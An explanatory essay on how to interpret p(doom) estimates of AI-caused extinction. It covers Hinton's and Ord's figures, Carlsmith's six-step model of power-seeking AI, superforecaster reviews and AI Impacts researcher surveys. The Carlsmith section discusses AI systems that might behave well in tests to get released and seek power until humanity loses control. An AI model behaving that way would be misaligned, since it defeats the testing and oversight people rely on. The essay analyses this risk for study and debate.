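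Critics of p(doom) often cite Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. The Cosmos Institute describes Knight's uncertainty as the kind that can't be given a number even in principle, and accuses forecasters of disguising it as risk. Knight himself was less strict, observing that people facing a single uncertain decision do express their opinion as a number of chances out of a hundred, and then feel about it as they would about any other probability. He thought that if the case really is unique, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable.

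Knight added that a sensible person rarely treats a decision in isolation, because errors in one decision tend to offset errors in others. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction fits that exception for everyone at once, because nobody would be left to make other decisions that could offset a mistaken estimate. Under Knight's argument, we can therefore still put a number on the probability of extinction, but we lose the usual reason to tolerate errors in it.

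A forecaster can state a range, such as 1% to 20%, instead of a single probability, and say that the evidence doesn't favour any value within it. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, a forecaster using single numbers would give a 50% chance of drawing red from either. One using ranges could give 50% for the first and 0% to 100% for the second, showing that they know far more about the first urn. Alexander thinks probabilities don't need to convey this because people can ask about the evidence, but newspaper readers who see "10%" in a headline have nobody to ask.

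A range can also show how much a single figure depends on the way someone summarises her own doubts. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk could equally plausibly be 0.01%, 0.1% or 20%. She could report the average, about 6.7%, or the middle value, 0.1%, without changing her mind. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average, although the middle value may be closer to what most people mean by a person's belief.

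The researcher still has to justify choosing 20% as the top of her range, and evidence too weak to establish a single figure may also be too weak to establish the ends of a range. A range of 0% to 100% would accurately express complete ignorance, but it wouldn't help anyone make a decision. It is more useful to know which evidence would change the estimate, and by how much.

### Whether a figure can justify coercion

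A probability can be meaningful but poorly supported, and even a well-supported probability isn't a sufficient reason to restrict what people do. Insurers have excellent evidence that 19-year-olds crash more often than older drivers, but that alone doesn't entitle a government to ban them from driving. Alexander mainly argues about whether a figure is meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him on that, but they deny that the AI figures are adequately supported and make a separate claim about what justifies government restrictions.

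That claim comes from liberal political philosophy, which holds that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds. But companies and researchers can't opt out when an official restricts the open release of AI models, so she has to be able to explain to them why the risk is high enough to justify it, and quoting an expert's estimate of 10% doesn't explain that. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction.

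This is a moral principle, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they say about evidence. Building a technology that may kill people who never agreed to the risk is also an imposition, so a critic could argue that the builders should have to show that the risk is low. Neither side can meet such a burden with the existing evidence, so whichever side bears it loses the argument. The choice of which side should bear it doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom).

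Governments act on serious threats without a precise probability. As Cosmos Institute observes, they fund preparations for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should spend much more on pandemic preparation. They cite a 2019 report, from a body convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Pandemics have happened before and the measures are cheap, so an official can defend the spending without claiming to know the exact risk.

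Stronger evidence may not arrive in time. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes that governments can class some risks as "speculative" and give them lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that, with an existential risk, it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence. They want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. That is reasonable if warning signs appear while there is still time to act on them, but nobody can estimate the chance of that from past cases either.

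## Examining a figure given by one person

It helps to know how a person arrived at their figure. Some people weigh up everything they know and name a number. Others split the route to extinction into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. The second method shows more of the reasoning, but the probability of each step is still a judgement.

### Judgement alone

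Geoffrey Hinton doesn't claim to have a method for his estimates. When an interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. By late 2024 he was telling BBC Radio 4 that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10–20%, as Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports. In a 2025 CBS interview he gave the same range for AI eventually taking control from humans, which is a different event, according to TechSpot. On another occasion he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes him as adding that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

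Hinton was still giving 10–20% in the autumn of 2026, even after huge advances in AI autonomy and hacking. Perhaps good news offset the bad, or perhaps his range was never precise enough for news to change it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Hinton uses his range that way, it shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 12% from 18%.

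The range is his own estimate adjusted for other people's opinions. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't normally give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. He thought a plausible figure that took account of everybody he knew was about 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes only the first part of this statement, so its readers see "more than 50 percent" but not the figure he preferred to give. The website accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

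Hinton didn't describe a formula, but we can estimate how much he deferred to his colleagues. If his own impression was 50% and he thought their estimates averaged 5%, he must have given his own view between a ninth and a third of the weight to arrive at 10–20%. Someone who hears "10–20%" and lowers it because other experts are less worried is repeating an adjustment Hinton already made. Anyone who can question a speaker directly should ask for both their private impression and their estimate adjusted for other people's views.

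Other researchers have been just as open about how little supports their figures. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, accepted a range of 10% to 90% in 2023. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was maybe a 5% chance, or maybe a 50% chance, that AI would cause human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20% to more than 80% in two years.

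In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at one in ten. He explained how he reached this figure, which makes it a little easier to inspect. He started from the view, common among experts, that AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost everything within the century. He then gave humanity an 80% chance of getting through that transition in charge of its own future. Combining the even chance of such AI with the remaining 20% chance of failure gives 10%. A critic can check the even chance against what experts say, but the 80% is Ord's own judgement. He warned that each of the book's estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%.

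### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

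His argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. We can call these systems advanced agents.

Carlsmith estimated each step on the condition that all the earlier ones were true.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Final result if only this step falls or rises by ten points |
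|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building advanced agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% or 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% or 5.8% |
| 3. Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9% or 6.4% |
| 4. Some agents in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3% or 5.9% |
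| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% or 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% or 5.4% (step capped at 100%) |

So 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 comes to about 5%.

He took the first probability from his forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion. He put the second at 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks that people want done. The remaining 20% mainly allowed for the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do these tasks instead.

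He found the third step the hardest to think about. Developers train AI systems by selecting for behaviour they can measure, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives that produce it. A system might also behave well in tests to get itself released. On the other hand, an agent only has to be safe in the situations it meets, testing should expose many problems, and fear of lawsuits and regulation would discourage companies from releasing systems they didn't trust. He also thought 50 years left a lot of time to make progress.

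If the third step held, he thought it fairly likely that somebody would use a dangerous agent anyway, and that competitors would feel they had to follow. But a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and he expected smaller accidents to give people some warning first. He also thought it far from inevitable that such damage would grow into a complete loss of human power, because disasters often lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. He admitted he hadn't thought very much about the last step.

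Small changes to the steps can change the result a lot if they all go in the same direction. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising every step by ten, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, nearly eight times as much. It is hard to imagine an argument that would settle whether the third step should be 40% or 50%, so the method can't distinguish between these results. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the steps gave a range from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. A person can also give each step a range of values instead of a single number, as Bates does in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

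The chain is still useful because each reader can replace the estimates she disagrees with. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain can set both to 100% and keep Carlsmith's estimates for everything that happens after people build the agents. The result is 9.9%, almost double the original figure.

### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. He explained the change in a 2023 essay. His original estimate of 5% assumed a 65% chance that people would build advanced agents, which meant a risk of only about 8% if they did. Faced with machines that outstripped people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would therefore have to be 92% sure that humanity would be fine. When he imagined being in that position, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

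Readers can check any figure that depends on a technology arriving by dividing it by the chance that the technology arrives, then asking whether the speaker would stand by the result.

Carlsmith's essay also describes a limit on how much people should expect their own estimates to rise. A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she says 5% but thinks there is a 60% chance that she will say 10% next year. That possibility alone adds six percentage points to the average, so she should already say at least 6%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold.

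This limit is strictest for extreme figures. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%, according to Scribner, which leaves a 0.01% chance of survival. If he is consistent, he must be at least 99% sure that nothing will ever persuade him to raise that chance to 1%. At the other extreme, Carlsmith discusses the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Thorstad should have thought there was at most a one in 10,000 chance that he would ever raise his estimate to 0.2%. Few people can be that confident that nothing will surprise them.

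By the same rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate probably wouldn't double, but it soon more than doubled. He considered whether new evidence could justify the change and decided he might simply have been wrong the first time. He urges people in this position to say "oops" and adopt the better number, even if it makes their earlier reasoning look bad. His revision is therefore better evidence of how unstable the first estimate was than of anything that happened in the world between 2021 and 2022.

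### Whether a long chain makes the risk look too small

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought his method had made his figure too low. Yudkowsky calls this problem the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses three versions of it in his 2021 report.

When people estimate the chance of a later step, they may not fully imagine that the earlier steps are true. Suppose the third and fourth steps each have an 80% chance if AI companies are careless and a 20% chance if they are careful, and that carelessness and care are equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, so a forecaster who treats them separately multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%. But if the third step is true, the companies are probably careless, which raises the chance of the fourth to 68% and makes the correct chance of both 34%.

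People may also be reluctant to use very high probabilities. If extinction requires six steps that each deserve 99%, its probability is about 94%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% would get 53%, and this underestimate gets worse with every step she adds. The same habit can exaggerate the risk if she lists what must go right to avoid extinction. If six safeguards must all hold and each deserves 99%, she would put the chance of extinction at 47% when it should be about 6%.

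Finally, the disaster could happen even if some of the steps were false. Someone might build advanced agents out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that falls short of Carlsmith's definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepted that his product was a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for the routes it left out. He deliberately excluded disasters in which people misuse AI that does what they ask, so his 5% covers less than many public p(doom) figures.

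To test the other two worries, he rewrote the argument with only three steps. He kept the chance that advanced agents become feasible at 65%. He put the chance that safe ones would be much harder to build at 35%, and the chance that unsafe ones in use would cause an existential catastrophe at 20%. The result was again about 5%, as it was in versions that asked about the chance of avoiding disaster. However, he didn't claim that the test proved much, because he had spent a long time thinking in the original six steps and had made the versions consistent with each other. He also pointed out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions.

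Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report as clear and well-reasoned, but he worried about the number of stages and thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. His own estimate gave 85%, 95% and 95% to almost the same three steps as Carlsmith's short version, which multiply to about 77%. The two men disagreed about how hard it is to make an advanced agent safe and how likely people are to recover from failure. The length of the chain can't explain most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, because both used three steps.

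### What superforecasters made of the same steps

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and estimate each step themselves. They first worked alone, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The results appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

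| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced agents feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six steps, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
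| Overall estimate | About 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous agents were more likely than Carlsmith did, but they expected people to be much better at containing them. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, while their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. Their lower overall estimate, 1% against his 5%, therefore doesn't reflect an expectation of slower progress or easier technical problems.

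The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their medians for each step. This can happen because the median for each step may come from a different person. Suppose three forecasters estimate two steps. The first gives 90% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, so multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' own overall estimates are 18%, 18% and 4%, which have a median of 18%.

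When asked a more direct question, they gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, AI out of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Dividing their 1% by the 80% they gave for the first step implies a risk of only about 1.3% by 2070 once advanced agents are feasible. The later deadline and broader event may explain the difference, but the way the organisers split up the question could also have affected the answer.

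Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. He found few persuasive arguments in the reviews, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He saw even less reason to defer on the last step, since whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. But that step doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

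He did concede that the superforecasters' lower numbers had to make him at least a little less confident that he was right to worry. If they had given higher numbers than his, he would have become more confident, so it would have been unfair to ignore the lower ones.

### Pressures on the speaker

Even people trying to be honest may have reasons to lean towards a higher or lower figure. Some of these reasons affect what they say in public, and others affect what they believe.

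One possible source of bias is who enters the field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily imagine it going terribly wrong. They add that worried people may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They argue this rather than measure it, but Carlsmith says much the same about himself. The people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, most of whom chose the work because they were worried, as he did. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but found it hard.

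Seismologists probably worry more about earthquakes than most people do, partly because they know more about the risk, so a field full of worried people isn't necessarily mistaken. Selection can also lower the estimates heard inside AI companies if the most worried employees resign, as Jacob Coxon did.

The wish to signal membership of a group can also affect a person's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor think that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. If Anyone Builds It complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards". Critics and believers have noticed similar behaviour, which makes it more likely to be real, but neither group measured how much it changes anyone's estimate. A low number could be an equally useful signal among people who find talk of extinction embarrassing.

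The evidence that money and careers affect what people say about extinction risk is mostly circumstantial. Harford points out that forecasts can attract attention and boost a reputation, citing Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who advertised his successes heavily although his methods didn't work especially well. In the other direction, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) suggests that American officials may have kept quiet about extinction because they feared for their political futures. So far, both explanations are guesses about motive. To show that money biases the numbers, someone would need to compare similarly knowledgeable people with and without a financial stake in AI.

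Hinton's own account is better evidence of how deference to colleagues changes an estimate, because he gave both his private impression and the figure he adjusted for other people's views. Deference lowered his figure by at least 30 percentage points. It would raise the figure of someone whose colleagues were more worried than she was.

Someone who gives a lower number than he believes may be deferring to other people's judgement or trying not to sound alarmist, and it is hard to tell which. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours publicly estimated a 1–10% chance of a severe AI catastrophe within a hundred years. A critic who had corresponded privately with researchers guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of lasting harm from unsolved safety problems above 10%. The two questions differed, and the critic was guessing, so this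 is only weak evidence that people were more worried in private than in public.

Gowers says he had resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared it would burden him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he believed there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He compares this with never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. This is one man's account, but it shows that self-interest can favour a low estimate even when no money is involved.

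People may also underestimate a danger because they can't picture it. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be frighteningly clever. If it is, she will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%, so she should say 42% today. But because the model is still abstract to her, she guesses that she would say only 20% after seeing a frighteningly clever one, and so she gives 18%. Carlsmith noticed a similar failure in himself when he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and organised a party. It surprised him, although a year earlier he would have called such an experiment very likely.

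Imagination can also make an estimate too high. A nervous flyer's estimate of the chance of a crash goes up when she boards the plane, even though she has learned nothing about the plane's safety. Carlsmith also worried that his scenario of AI seizing power was very specific, and that such predictions usually turn out to be wrong.

Neither these pressures nor the suspicion that the warnings are marketing shows that a figure is false. Readers can examine Carlsmith's six steps without considering his motives. Motives matter more when someone gives a number without an argument, because the only reason to accept it is trust in the speaker.

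Correcting an estimate for bias requires another guess. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* revises an estimate its author made in 2025, when he worked through a series of claims about AI and got a 37.5% chance of doom. That seemed far too high to him, so he cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and other people's opinions. A year later he got 42.2% from the claims, but he had decided that his earlier corrections were a mistake. Instead, he averaged his result with the superforecasters' 0.88%, giving their figure 60% of the weight, and got 17.42%. The superforecasters' figure was for the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which isn't quite the event he was estimating.

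If he had used the new correction in 2025, his figure that year would have been about 15.5%. So roughly 12 percentage points of the 14-point increase came from changing the correction, and only two from changing his mind about AI. He called the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". With the 80% weight he says he gave the superforecasters the year before, the same method would have given 9.1%.

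## Examining a survey of researchers

Surveying many researchers avoids some of the problems with relying on one speaker. When hundreds of people answer privately, one person's loyalty to colleagues or fear of sounding alarmist hardly affects the result, but pressures shared by the whole field would still affect it. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, and the wording of a question can change the answers a great deal.

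The longest-running surveys on extinction from AI come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest results. It came out in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old, so they can't reflect anything that happened in 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

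### The December 2024 results

AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10% (2,052) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline, and it covered permanent loss of control as well as extinction. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to this question or one of two variants. One added a deadline of a hundred years, and the other covered only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI.

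The mean answer to the main question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Portfolio also reports combined results for all three versions, which 1,489 people answered. Their mean answer was 18.2%. Of these people, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

| Round | Respondents | Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
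|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5%, from a different question |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% or more, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, main question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10%, main question |

The 2016 figure comes from a question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a probability to each of five outcomes, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The 5% is conditional on somebody building such machines.

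The median in the table doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so researchers did not necessarily become twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. This happens when the share who say 10% or more passes one half. In 2023 that share was between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

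The share of respondents at or above 10% in 2024 was only just over half, and 91 of the 1,580 respondents answered none of the three versions of the question. If all 91 had said less than 10%, the share would have been 48% and the combined median would have been below 10%. The rise in the median is therefore weak evidence that opinion changed, and "about half of the respondents said 10% or more" is a safer summary than "the typical researcher says 10%".

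### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the spread of the December 2024 answers. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, half said 10% or less, and three-quarters said 25% or less. The remaining quarter gave higher figures, up to 100%.

This means that the most worried quarter of the researchers account for at least half of the mean. If we divide the respondents into four equal groups, from the least worried to the most, the first group can have averaged at most 1%, the second at most 10% and the third at most 25%. For the overall mean to reach 18.3%, the fourth group must have averaged at least 37%.

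The median doesn't show how worried the most worried group was. It would still have been 10% if everybody in that group had answered 100%. The median and the mean also show little about the least worried group. If everybody in that group had answered one in a billion, the median wouldn't have changed and the mean would have fallen by at most a quarter of a percentage point. A newspaper that prints only the median or the mean, without the spread, leaves out most of what the survey found.

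The respondents disagreed about the size of the risk, but about three-quarters of them put it at 1% or more. If those who wrote "1%" really meant one in a hundred, most respondents agreed that the risk isn't negligible. Hanania's conclusion that the field can't agree on anything, which leaves an outsider without a consensus to trust, would then hold only for the size of the risk.

### What non-response can and cannot do

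About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't reply. The response rate in the previous round was 15%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 18,459 of its 20,066 emails reached a working address and 2,778 people replied. More replies reduce random error, but if worried people are more likely to reply, a survey of 20,000 will be as biased as a survey of 200.

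*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results, and a reader objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Paul Christiano, whose estimates appear earlier, asked how large the resulting bias could be.

Nonresponse bias could in principle be enormous. If half of the 15% who replied put the risk at 5% or more, they make up only 7.5% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and we have no answers from the 85% who didn't reply. But a large bias requires a large difference in willingness to reply. Suppose only a quarter of all the researchers contacted put the risk at 5% or more, although half of the respondents did. Then 30% of that quarter must have replied, three times the 10% response rate among the others.

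AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers were more likely to answer. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, which should attract some who have no strong feelings about the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out before an extinction question, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped it, counting them would have left the 2023 median at 5%.

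AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate probably reduced the overall figure. Neither difference in response rate is close to threefold, although sex and education are only rough indicators of what someone thinks about AI.

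The most useful check is the median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced the 2023 result. But the check covers only people who answered. Researchers who ignored the invitation because they dislike speculation about the future might have given far lower figures than colleagues who had thought just as little about the subject but replied.

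The December 2024 answers also suggest that people alarmed about extinction did not dominate the sample, because respondents were split almost evenly over the pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its current pace.

Other kinds of selection are harder to measure. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This could bias the answers in either direction, since people who expect AI to become powerful may fear it, welcome it, or both.

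So non-response could have moved the result modestly, and it may well have decided whether the 2024 median was 5% or 10%. It is much less likely that almost all researchers dismiss the danger and non-response produced a sample in which half say 10% or more.

### When a part gets a higher probability than the whole

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because the first possibility includes the second and so must be at least as likely.

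Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average. The wording probably affected the answers. A question about losing control suggests how the outcome could come about, which makes it easier to picture. Someone who asks himself whether he will miss tomorrow's flight may think of his good record and say 2%. If he asks whether a traffic jam on the way to the airport will make him miss it, he pictures the jam and may say 5%.

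thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post about the 2023 round, called it "full of contradictions". Readers discussed whether some of these had innocent explanations in the comments on *AI Impacts survey December 2023 edition*, a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that some questions had a hundred-year deadline and others had none. Another suggestion was that some respondents might think severe disempowerment would be good, in which case they could consistently give it a higher probability than an "extremely bad" outcome. Both points are fair, but neither explains why naming a cause should raise the probability.

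The forecasts of AI progress contain a bigger inconsistency. In December 2024 researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could surely do every job, so the dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts has usually led with the earlier date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) admitted that the forecast she announced that year "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations.

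If AI Impacts asked everyone both questions side by side, many people would notice the conflict and correct it. Their answers would then be consistent, but might not be more accurate. Someone who had said 5% for the whole and 10% for the part could satisfy the rule by either raising the first or lowering the second. Asking different people different questions has the advantage of showing how much the wording matters.

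Another objection is that asking about extinction suggests the idea to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think this framing promotes the belief that AI threatens humanity's existence. An open question avoids that problem. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.

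This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still be more concerned about misinformation, which she sees every day. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. About 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. AI Impacts criticises the rival survey's methods, particularly its 4% response rate. AI Impacts isn't a neutral judge, since it runs a competing survey, but a low response rate is a problem whether the result is reassuring or alarming.

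AI Impacts sees little reason to think that its respondents' forecasts are highly reliable. It recommends treating them as rough estimates, and thinks they are often a better reason to start more careful research than to act on the exact numbers. It values the survey mainly because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. A survey can refute that claim even if every respondent is a poor forecaster, because the claim is about what researchers believe. Showing that their beliefs are likely to be true requires further argument.

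### Percentages and odds

Changing the format of the answer can have a much larger effect than any of these. A follow-up study to the 2022 forecasting tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction. Their estimates were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds and gave examples of rare events than when it asked for a percentage. At that ratio, a typical answer of 5% would become one in 20 million.

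Asking for a percentage could push answers up. People are used to whole numbers between 0 and 100, and the smallest of those above zero is 1%. Few people think in numbers like 0.000005%, which is one in 20 million. Someone who believes that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the bottom of the scale.

The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate, or closer to what people believed. Someone who has just read about several very rare events may assume that the right answer is also very small. When people answer in odds, each extra zero makes the estimate ten times lower but takes no more thought than the last one. A person who writes "one in 10 million" may mean the same thing as someone who writes 1%. The safest conclusion is that many people have no stable number in mind, and that their answers depend heavily on the format of the question.

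The comparison also changes two things at once. Researchers could find out which mattered more by running four versions of the question, asking for a percentage or for odds, with or without the examples. A further version could ask for odds but give examples of common events, such as rolling a six. If answers rose again, the examples would account for most of the difference.

The follow-up tested the public, so we can't infer from it how AI researchers would respond. Researchers use probabilities in their work and may be less easily swayed. But they could also have trouble with very small ones, and one concern AI Impacts lists about its survey is that people who say 5% may mean something more like 0.01% or 0.000001%. The survey's respondents typed in their own numbers, though, so they could enter tiny ones, and a quarter said 1% or less.

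The researchers' other answers make a millionfold error seem unlikely for most of them. If the 2024 median of 10% were a million times too high, the figure should have been one in 10 million. It would then be odd for nearly half of respondents to think a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, or for 72% to want more AI safety research. This is only indirect evidence, because people do worry about remote dangers and there are other reasons to want safety research. It also doesn't rule out smaller errors. A researcher who says 5% but would settle on 0.5% after some thought could give the same answers about concern.

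Until somebody runs the same experiment on researchers, we should trust the surveys more when they show that many researchers take the risk seriously than when they suggest a particular percentage.

### Better ways to ask about small probabilities

AI Impacts already takes some precautions. It had test respondents explain aloud, while taking the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they arrived at their answers. It also asks about several subjects in more than one way, and keeps the wordings almost unchanged from year to year. If a wording inflates the answers by the same amount every time, a change between rounds can still be informative. But these precautions mostly reveal problems with people's answers, and don't show which wording produces the answers closest to what people believe.

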